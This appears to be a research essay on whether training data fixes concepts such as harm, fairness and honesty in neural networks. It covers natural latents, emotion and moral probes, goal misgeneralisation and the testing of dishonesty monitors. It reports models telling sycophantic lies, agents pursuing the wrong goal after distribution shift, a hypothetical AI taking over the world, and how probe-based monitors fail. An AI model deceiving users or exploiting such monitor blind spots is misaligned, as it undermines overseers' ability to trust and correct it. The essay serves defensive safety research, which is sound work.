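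This may explain why neurons have peaked curves for angle and monotonic curves for contrast or loudness. An animal makes much the same movements towards a bar at any angle, but a loud sound or a high-contrast object is more likely than a faint one to require action. Binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth, is an intermediate case. Objects far in front of or behind the point the eyes are looking at usually require one particular eye movement, while objects near that point allow many actions. The model predicts a mixture of peaked and monotonic curves for disparity, and recordings from visual area V4 show this mixture.

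The objective matters more here than in efficient coding, where changing it altered how much sensitivity common stimuli received but not which stimuli received the most. However, Salinas assumed the desired motor responses instead of measuring them. The actions also don't fully determine the sensory code, because the motor neurons can undo any invertible linear mixing of the sensory neurons. Salinas avoided this ambiguity by allowing only a family of simple peaked and monotonic tuning curves. The calculation therefore shows which of these shapes suits an animal's actions, but it doesn't show that the actions alone would produce either shape.

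### Features and the three factors

The table shows how the main features respond to each factor. "Untested" marks a factor that none of the cited experiments changed on its own.

| Feature | Data | Objective | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that a first layer favours | Change as theory predicts | Similar with true or random labels; change with labels based on one patch component | Similar across convolutional networks |
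| Localised, oriented filters | Replaced by dots or gratings when the images consist of these | Appear with sparse coding, ICA and classification | Absent from ordinary fully connected classifiers |
| Extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal | Mostly moves when the photographs rotate | Untested in image networks | Present in three architectures; overlapping pooling adds to it |
| Circle of months | Survives removal of month pairs in word embeddings; untested in language models | Untested | Untested |
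| Universal object dimensions | Similar across web photographs; weaker with faces only; untested with satellite or cell images | Change with the task | No significant effect |
| Edge, colour and texture information in late layers | Untested | Declines in classifiers but not in two other networks | Declines in both convolutional and transformer classifiers |
| Preference for shape over texture | Rises with a developmental diet; depends on the order of images | The diet works with and without labels | The diet works in nine architectures |
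| Preference for faces | Weaker without faces | Appears with and without labels | Weak preference possible before training |
| Peaked or monotonic tuning curves | Stimulus probabilities alone do not produce monotonic curves | Depend on the required actions | Untested |

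## Whether data could fix concepts that human values depend on

Most of the features in that table concern how things look. Judgements of good and bad rely on *value-relevant concepts* such as harm, consent and honesty. If data fixed these concepts too, an AI system could acquire them by learning from the right data, and nobody would have to define them. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

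1. The statistics of human experience fix certain human concepts.
2. Models learn from data with the same relevant statistics.
3. People and models belong to the same class of learners, so whatever these statistics fix for people they also fix for models.
4. Value-relevant concepts are among the concepts that these statistics fix.

If all four premises are true, models will have value-relevant concepts. But a premise may hold for one concept and fail for another.

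### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- *Human compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
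- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners acquire and use approximately the same summaries.

Gas in a box is the standard example. To predict how the gas will affect its surroundings, an engineer needs its temperature, pressure and volume but not the position of each molecule, because collisions soon scramble such details. Wentworth thinks that trees, cars and other people are summaries in the same way that temperature, pressure and volume are. People care about these things, so the hypothesis also covers the "inputs to human values".

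An early simulation supported abstractability. According to a newsletter summary posted under Wentworth's post, two distant regions of a random network, each with 110 variables, shared only about three to ten dimensions of information. The simulation could not test human compatibility because people have no concepts for the parts of random networks.

### What natural latents guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a version of the convergence claim. A *latent* is a variable that a learner infers instead of observing, such as the temperature of a gas. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Each latent Λ must satisfy *mediation*,

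P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ),

which means that it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ reveal about each other. Alice's latent is *natural* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

According to the theorem, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if Alice's is natural. If it is natural, X₁ and X₂ both contain it, and Bob's latent must contain everything they have in common. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so the guarantee holds only if Alice's latent is a function of each one alone.

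Most interesting concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem includes a bound on the error. For example, suppose Alice's latent is which of two equally likely coins was flipped, one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that does so 10% of the time, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of flips of that coin. If each batch is a single flip, one batch leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Bob's latent may then leave up to twice as much, 0.94 bits. The coin's identity is only 1 bit, so the bound guarantees very little. With ten flips per batch, the bound falls to about 0.005 bits. A concept is therefore natural in this sense when separate pieces of evidence each reveal it almost completely.

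Natural latents do not always exist, and Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Even when the theorem applies, it puts few limits on how Alice's concept is computed from Bob's latent. If Bob merely stores X₁, Alice's concept can be computed from what he stored, but he has not learned it in any useful sense. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that a network and a person could make similar predictions with completely different internal concepts. Wentworth and Lorell still expect learners with limited capacity to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the two parts, but this argument is informal and not part of the proof.

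### Five concepts

The species of a tree comes close to being a natural latent. We can identify the species from either a leaf or a piece of bark, and once we know it, the leaf gives us little more information about the bark. Concepts that human values depend on are harder cases. The table shows how the first three premises apply to a tree and to four such concepts.

| Concept | Do the statistics of experience fix it? | Do models' data have the same statistics? | Are people and models similar enough? |
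|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Probably. Trunks, branches and leaves occur together | Yes, in photographs | Probably |
| Pain | Partly. Injury, crying and withdrawal occur together, but the feeling comes from the body | Only for outward signs and descriptions | Perhaps for causes and effects, but there is no evidence for the feeling |
| Harm | Not from movements alone. A surgeon and an attacker both cut | Mostly through descriptions | Doubtful if people judge harm by sympathy |
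| Consent | Not from movements alone. Borrowing a car can look like stealing it | Partly. Text includes contracts and court cases but little tone of voice | Perhaps, if both need to predict how people will react |
| Fairness | Not uniquely. Equal shares and shares in proportion to work can both seem fair | Yes, including the disagreement | Doubtful if the concept depends on innate instincts |

A commenter under Wentworth's post draws a similar contrast between trees and justice. A learner can recover a human concept from the world only if the concept depends mainly on the things it refers to. Human ideas of justice probably also depend on social instincts that could have evolved differently. Psychologists have had trouble treating fairness as a single concept. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that recent versions of one leading theory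 split fairness into equality and proportionality.

### Concepts that depend on interests

The surgeon and the attacker illustrate a general objection to premise 4. Value-relevant concepts group events by how they affect human interests, not by physical similarity, so these concepts depend on an objective as well as on data.

The commenter under Wentworth's post who contrasted trees with justice makes a similar point about compression. A summary that leaves something out should keep what matters most to its user, whereas one that keeps everything can be the same for every purpose. Suppose mushrooms are red or brown and edible or poisonous, with all four combinations equally common. A learner that can store only one bit about each mushroom has no statistical reason to prefer either property, but a cook should store whether it is edible and a painter should store its colour.

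Wentworth replies in the comments that interests affect which concepts a mind uses but not which concepts are available. Aliens who cared about nothing on Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree, but no mind would have a natural concept that was almost the concept of a tree. Similarly, clustering algorithms may find two, three or six groups in the same data, but not a continuous range of groupings in between.

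This reply works better for the concept of a tree than for the concept of fairness. A learner could have concepts of both equality and proportionality, and the statistics of how people divide goods might still not show which one "fair" refers to.

A stronger reply is that human interests affect what people do and say. People thank surgeons and call the police about attackers, so distinguishing a surgeon's cut from an attacker's helps a learner predict human behaviour, even if the learner doesn't value anyone's welfare. Wentworth agrees with a commenter that a concept can become natural because influential people use it. For example, knowing whether someone consented helps to predict what a court will decide.

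If so, the human objective shapes the model through the data, and the model doesn't need to have the same objective. This makes premise 4 more plausible, but only for models whose data include enough human behaviour. We shouldn't expect a network trained only on microscope images of cells, for example, to represent consent.

### The world or human usage

The data of a language model contain more than traces of human interests. They include millions of passages in which people have already called something harmful, fair or dishonest. Suppose that a person and a language model agree about which acts are harmful. There are two possible explanations:

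- The world fixed the concept of harm for both of them.
- People's interests and experience gave them the concept, they applied it in writing, and the model learned how they use it.

In the second case, text fixes the concept for language models, so their agreement with people is no evidence that the world fixed it for people. Agreement therefore provides little support for premise 1. A commenter under Wentworth's post sees learning concepts from text as an advantage, because a system that learns to predict English captions has to learn the categories of English speakers.

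*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker alternative to Wentworth's view. Different learners may acquire the same concept because they learn from similar data under similar pressures, such as the need to compress, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes. In that case the agreement is real but may depend on the architecture or the training. The post applies this to the concept of good and leaves open whether models have learned a natural concept or one that only resembles the human concept under current conditions.

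Changing how moral words are used in the training text would be more informative than removing them. Researchers could rewrite a body of text so that people in it consistently call proportional shares fair and equal shares unfair, then train a model on it. If the model's concept of fairness followed the new usage, the usage would have fixed it. Removing moral words would not separate the two explanations. Karkada and colleagues recovered the circle of months without the month pairs because seasons affect so many other words, and a text without the word "harm" would similarly still mention apologies, hospitals and trials.

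Research on truth suggests that usage affects which concept a model learns. Earlier studies found a simple notion of truth in models, which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes as consistency with the majority of training examples. By that standard, a falsehood that most texts repeat would count as true.

### Emotions in language models

Different models may share concepts that human values depend on, wherever those concepts come from. Some of the best evidence is about emotions, for which psychologists have large collections of human ratings. Two standard ratings are *valence* (how pleasant something is) and *arousal* (how agitated or calm it makes people).

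Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used sparse autoencoders to find the features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B that respond to English and Chinese words for 26 emotions. They then used features to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features in both languages' emotion sets predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and better than features in neither set. Predictions also transferred from one language to the other, though less accurately. This shows that one network can use the same features in two languages, which is a weaker result than finding them in separate networks that each learned one language.

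*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares emotion maps from two models with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and in 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work. They had it write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions to get a direction, or "emotion vector". Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first principal component of these vectors correlated at 0.81 with valence, and the second at 0.66 with arousal.

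Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because even simple word embeddings might have a similar structure. If so, the pairwise statistics of text may be enough to produce that structure, as they are for the circle of months. But the vectors respond to more than emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user reported taking 1,000, although the rest of the message was identical and cheerful.

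### Moral concepts and truth

Studies of moral concepts often use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral judgement into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care is the closest of these to the concept of harm.

Yu and colleagues looked for these five concerns in 14 language models from four families. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and seven were versions trained further to follow instructions. For each concern, they found a direction by comparing a model's average activity on about 200 moral scenarios with its activity on other scenarios. They then tested the direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled. The directions separated the posts significantly for all 35 combinations of base model and concern, so they do not depend on training models to be helpful or harmless.

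The separation was sometimes small. Yu and colleagues report only that a labelled post outranked a comparison post more than 55% of the time in every case, compared with 50% by chance. They also chose the best layer for each case, which tends to inflate scores. Further training strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B but weakened it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied how such directions relate to one another in three models from the research institute Ai2, and added a sixth concern, liberty. For each concern, the study trained a *linear probe* on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activity that separates two kinds of text, and its weights give a direction. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the six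 moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense and topic.

Moral concerns therefore have something in common in these models, but it may not be specifically moral, because moral sentences are also emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson notes this but did not control for it. The directions showed no sign of the two sets of concerns that the theory predicts, one about protecting individuals and the other about binding groups together. But six concerns can be divided into two sets of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold for significance.

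Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement to the statistics of the training text. This is plausible, because a model with a different architecture had a similar arrangement, which meets part of the first test for a feature fixed by the data. But all three models had learned from comparable text, so the study did not try the second test, which is to see what happens when the text changes.

Research on honesty mostly measures truth, which is related but different, since an honestly mistaken person says something false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. The probes worked well across most of these areas but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Some truth directions covered many areas and others only one. Poulis,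 Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the directions also vary with the layer, the type of task and the model's instructions. A single truth direction therefore does not reliably detect honesty.

The evidence for premise 4 is fairly good for the main dimensions of emotion, weaker for care and fairness, and mixed for honesty. None of these studies tested consent.

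Models with similar concepts of loyalty and fairness can still make different moral judgements if they give those concepts different weight. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared many models' answers to a moral survey with those of a representative human sample. The models relied on different concerns from people and from one another, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities.

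### Having a concept and being motivated by it

The argument's conclusion is only that models will *have* value-relevant concepts, not that they will act on them. A swindler needs to understand honesty to appear honest. Similarly, representing harm would help a language model predict the speech of fictional villains.

Suppose that a system chooses the action a with the highest score

S(a) = b(a) − c·h(a),

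where h(a) is the harm it expects from the action, b(a) is every other benefit, and c is the weight it gives to harm. With c = 2 it avoids harm, with c = 0 it ignores harm, and with c = −1 it seeks harm out. All three systems can have the same concept h. Even if data fix h, the objective may still determine c.

A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that people, too, understand both egoism and altruism without being completely egoistic or altruistic. Wentworth also accepts that a precise concept is not enough for safety. In the comments on the project post, he imagines an AI with a perfect specification of a strawberry on a plate. The AI would produce a real strawberry, but it might take over the world in the process.

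Researchers can test whether a concept affects behaviour by *steering*, or adding a direction to a model's activity while it runs. Yu and colleagues found that steering changed answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern. Adding a direction strengthened the concern, and subtracting it weakened it. The directions therefore affect the models' answers, but the experiment does not show how much a concern such as care influences those answers without steering.

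Sofroniew and colleagues came closer to measuring motivation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between activities, two at a time, from a list of 64, and converted the choices to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Emotion concepts therefore influence what this model says it prefers. However, its developers had trained it to play a helpful and harmless assistant, so its preferences are not evidence that learning the concepts from text was enough to make it care about them.

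## What distribution shift does to learned concepts

A model that learns to recognise and avoid harm does so from particular data. Once in use, it has to handle people, languages and situations that were rare or absent in those data. Researchers call this difference between training inputs and later inputs a *distribution shift*.

Distribution shift can damage a learned concept in two ways. If the system has stopped learning, its features stay the same but may no longer indicate what they used to. If it is still learning, the features can change to fit the new data. Language models face both problems because their weights usually stay fixed during use, but developers may later train them further.

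Further training is more likely to change features learned from data than properties that come from the architecture, such as a convolutional network's use of the same filters everywhere in the image. So if the statistics of text determine the concept of harm, we can expect many models to learn it, but we should also expect training on sufficiently different text to change it.

### Two cues for distress

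Suppose a system is meant to detect distress in people, and its inputs contain two cues: real distress r, perhaps measured from the body, and expressed distress e, from words and faces. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data their correlation ρ is 0.9, because people mostly show what they feel.

If the system can keep only one number for each person, the sum r + e preserves the most information about the two cues. It is their first principal component and accounts for 95% of their variance. Its correlation with real distress is

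(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2),

which is 0.97 when ρ = 0.9. A test on data like these would hardly reveal that the system is not measuring real distress itself.

Suppose the system moves to a place where people hide or exaggerate their distress. The table shows what happens if its code stays fixed and what it would learn if retrained on the new data.

| ρ in the new data | Fixed code's correlation with real distress | Code after retraining |
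|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | The sum, r + e |
| 0 | 0.71 | No preferred direction |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | The difference, r − e |

When ρ = 0, every direction has the same variance, so the learned feature depends on details such as the starting weights. When ρ = −0.5, the people in most distress tend to show the least. The difference r − e then has the highest variance, and its correlation with real distress is 0.87. After retraining, the system's new code is this difference, which tracks real distress better than the old code, the sum, would. But the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so a monitor built to read the old code would get no information from the new one.

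A system with room for two numbers could keep both cues and avoid the problem. It might still learn the distinction late, because the difference between the cues accounts for only 5% of the variance in the training data. In the linear model of gradient descent that Benjamin and colleagues used, the sum would reach 94% of its full strength when the difference had reached only 14%.

### Agreement that ends with the training data

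Two learners that agree on all the training data can diverge when the distribution shifts. Suppose everyone in the training data shows exactly what they feel, so ρ = 1, and one learner represents r while the other represents e. Their activities are identical for every training input, so no similarity measure computed on those inputs can distinguish them. If ρ is 0 in the new data, the correlation between their activities falls from 1 to 0. The uniqueness theorems allow this because they don't cover inputs that could not occur in training.

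Agreement among more learners would not show that they had learned the feature people care about. If a hundred learners all learned a feature for expressed distress, we would know only that the data and the learners' shared inductive biases lead to that feature.

The same ambiguity affects goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both make the same behaviour optimal in every training situation. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. If the agent keeps its skills in those situations, researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

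Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

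In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data did not favour colour over shape, so the preference for colour came from the learner. An agent with a different architecture or learning rule might have chosen the line.

### How many exceptions does a learner need?

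*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies training sets in which a small proportion α of situations distinguish the true goal from a substitute. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that always follows the substitute loses at most 1 point in each of these situations and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average score can therefore produce this agent whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if 1% of situations distinguish the goals and training stops within 0.02 of the best average score, the agent may have learned the wrong goal.

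In two of three simple maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. The share of such levels a learner needs therefore varies even between similar tasks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a method that chooses training situations by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score in a situation and the agent's own score. An agent that ignores the true goal has high regret exactly in the situations that separate that goal from the one it pursues, so it trains on more of them. They proved that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score under any new mixture of the available situations. In the game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner, every version of the method worked when only 1% of levels separated the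 goals. But in the most complex game, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score poorly.

The proof assumes that the situations available for training include some that separate the two cues, and that the reward in those situations is correct. Both assumptions are harder to meet for distress than for cheese. The useful examples are people who suffer without showing it and people who pretend to suffer, but the people labeling the data may also have only expressions to go by, and would then label these examples incorrectly.

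### Probes for truth on new kinds of text

A linear probe trained on one kind of text may fail on another because the model no longer represents the concept clearly, or because it represents the concept in a direction that the probe does not measure.

Changing the format of a sentence can reverse a probe's answers. Poulis and colleagues trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using plain sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is completely reversed. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on plain sentences, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both.

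This resembles the example with two cues. A plain sentence of this kind is true exactly when the city and the country belong together, and a negated one exactly when they do not. A probe that detected whether they belong together would be right about every plain sentence and wrong about every negated one. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both kinds of sentence. The two directions were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

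Other tests of transfer have had mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also tested probes on negated sentences, across six topics, and suggests that transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. But it counted any score above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard for a safety monitor. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others, and that probes for different tasks learned perpendicular directions.

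Ying and colleagues' probes in Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on. They also succeeded on other kinds, including ethical statements, which in this study describe behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information. This is some evidence that a probe can generalize from facts to conduct. None of these studies tested a probe for harm.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues collected these lies by asking the model a science question, asking it again after a supposed expert had suggested an answer, and keeping the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer. The probes also scored about 0.55 when the user had asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth would have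 scored 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have scored 1, so the probes tracked neither consistently.

A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each kind. The model therefore had a direction that worked for all of them, but examples of only one kind were not enough to find it.

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer. For two probes with weights a and b, they calculated

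(aᵀΣb) / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the model's activity on the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on those data, and it explained 98% of the variation in transfer. The ordinary cosine between the weights explained 56%. The distress example shows why. The weights for the sum are (1, 1) and those for real distress are (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.71 whatever the data. The formula gives √((1 + ρ)/2), which changes as the cues separate.

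Further training also moved these directions. Ying and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to act as assistants. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both base models, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-weight assistant and 0.59 in the 8-billion-weight one. The new text may not be the only cause of this change, because assistant training usually changes the objective as well as the data.

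### When the representation itself degrades

Researchers can test whether the information is still present after a shift by training a new probe on the shifted data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on ten language models and four sets of true and false statements. The researchers added typing errors and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also measured each version's *perplexity*, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. For instance, the perplexity is 20 if the model gives every word or word piece a probability of 1/20.

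In every set of statements, newly trained probes separated true from false less well as perplexity rose. Translation reduced the separation even more than expected from its perplexity. Negation did not reduce it when a new nonlinear probe could learn from negated sentences. So the model may still separate true from false when a probe that wasn't trained on negated sentences fails on them. But if even a new probe fails on misspelled or translated sentences, the representation itself has probably become less clear.

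More capable models and more data may not solve this. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the least robust under the nonlinear probe, though robustness improved slightly with size under a method based on the model's own answers. The models were more robust on sociology than on world history, but not consistently more robust on topics that were more predictable to them. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural, so the results may exaggerate what would happen with ordinary users.

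### Brains, networks and unfamiliar images

People and networks can also agree more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) scanned eight people's brains as they viewed 284 artificial or altered images. The same people had already viewed thousands of natural scenes in the scanner. The researchers used the natural scenes to fit linear models that predict brain responses from a network's activity, then tested these models on the new images without refitting them.

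In both early and later visual areas, the models predicted responses to the new images less accurately than responses to natural scenes not used in training. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of image. With a vision transformer, the models explained about 40% of the explainable variation for scenes that were upside down, reduced to black and white or redrawn as lines, about the same as for ordinary scenes, but only 13% for spiral stripes. Accuracy tended to be lower for types of image that evoked brain responses further from those to natural scenes.

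Differences between networks were also larger on unfamiliar images. On natural scenes, models based on AlexNet and models based on the transformer differed by at most 10 percentage points in any part of the visual cortex. On the unfamiliar images, the difference reached 25 points, in the transformer's favour. For two networks with the same architecture, one trained with labels and one without, the largest difference grew from 5 points to 10.

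These failures could come from the linear map from network to brain, so they do not show that the networks lack the brain's features. Gifford and colleagues also note that the new scans used a different task and timing. When they repeated their analysis with natural scenes from separate scanning sessions, the new images still gave worse results. Most of the new images are simple patterns that mainly activate early visual areas, so the experiment tests features such as edges better than it tests concepts.

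### Training on human judgements

Developers can add human judgements to the training rather than rely on the data alone to produce a robust concept. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) began with 4.7 million human answers about which of three objects was the odd one out. They adjusted a large vision model to imitate these answers and used it to label 10 million new sets of three photographs. They then trained several other vision models on the new labels.

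Before this training, one classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented lizards as closer to other animals. The models also handled distribution shift better. They improved on all four tests in which the new photographs came from different subgroups of the same categories. On natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. When learning a new category from one example, the models improved in 32 of 40 cases.

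A likely reason is that people judge objects by what they are, so their answers separate cues that usually go together, such as being an animal and having an animal's texture. This is encouraging for concepts that involve values, but people agree less about what is fair than about which animals are lizards. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that judgements may vary across individuals and cultures, and that developers may not want to copy the flaws and contradictions in human judgement.

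### Concepts with many cues

The distress example is pessimistic because it has only two cues. Suppose instead that a concept h has variance 1 and that each of ten cues equals h plus its own random error, also with variance 1. The average of the ten cues has a correlation of √(10/11) ≈ 0.95 with h. Now let five of the cues turn into unrelated noise with the same variance as before. The old average still has a correlation of

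5 / √(25 + 5 + 10) ≈ 0.79

with h. With only two cues, losing one would reduce the correlation from 0.82 to 0.50.

Continued learning would help in the ten-cue case. The five working cues still vary together, so the first principal component of the new data is their average, which correlates with h at 0.91. Similarly, the circle of months survived the removal of month pairs because the seasons affect many other words, as Karkada and colleagues showed.

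Continued learning repairs the concept if cues fail separately but replaces it if most of them change together. Suppose that six of the ten cues start to follow a different variable g, each with its own error, while four still follow h. The old average now has a correlation of 0.51 with h. If the system trains again, its first principal component becomes the average of the six cues that follow g, because they are the larger group, and this new average has a correlation of 0 with h.

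The cues for value-relevant concepts may change together in this way. Someone who pretends to be in distress changes their words, tone and expression at once. If most of the text a model later learns from describes a harmful practice approvingly, many verbal cues for harm will also change together.

### What to check before relying on a monitor

Developers may want a monitor that detects a concept such as dishonesty in a model's activity. The concept is more likely to remain stable if it has many cues that fail independently, the training data include correctly labelled cases where the cues disagree, and the model has enough capacity to represent the cues separately. Later training must also include such cases, or the model may lose the distinction.

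A high score on data like the training data cannot show whether these conditions hold. Testers first need to list what else the monitor might be reading and find examples that separate each possibility from the concept itself. For dishonesty, the list might begin like this:

| What the monitor might read | Examples that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Falsehood | Honest mistakes, and true statements chosen to mislead |
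| Disagreement with the user | Polite corrections, and lies that flatter the user |
| Words such as "lie" or "pretend" | Fiction that the user asked for, and lies in neutral language |
| English phrasing | The same statements in other languages |

Testers can estimate how well the monitor will detect kinds of dishonesty that nobody has listed by training it on several kinds and testing it on one left out completely. They should also compare layers, because a probe from an early layer can appear perfect but fail on negated sentences. If the monitor fails, training a new probe on the failed examples will help show whether the model still represents the concept. If it does, a broader set of training examples may be enough to repair the monitor. Otherwise, the model itself needs to change.

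An automated search could look for more failures, much as the regret method looks for situations where an agent does badly. However, it can find only the kinds of situation it can generate.

Developers need to repeat all these tests whenever the model is trained further. Between tests, they can run separate probes for different cues, such as falsehood and the intention to mislead, and track how strongly the probes' outputs correlate on new inputs, which requires no labels. If the correlation falls well below its value in the training data, the cues probably no longer occur together as often, and developers need to test the monitor on new labelled examples before relying on it again.
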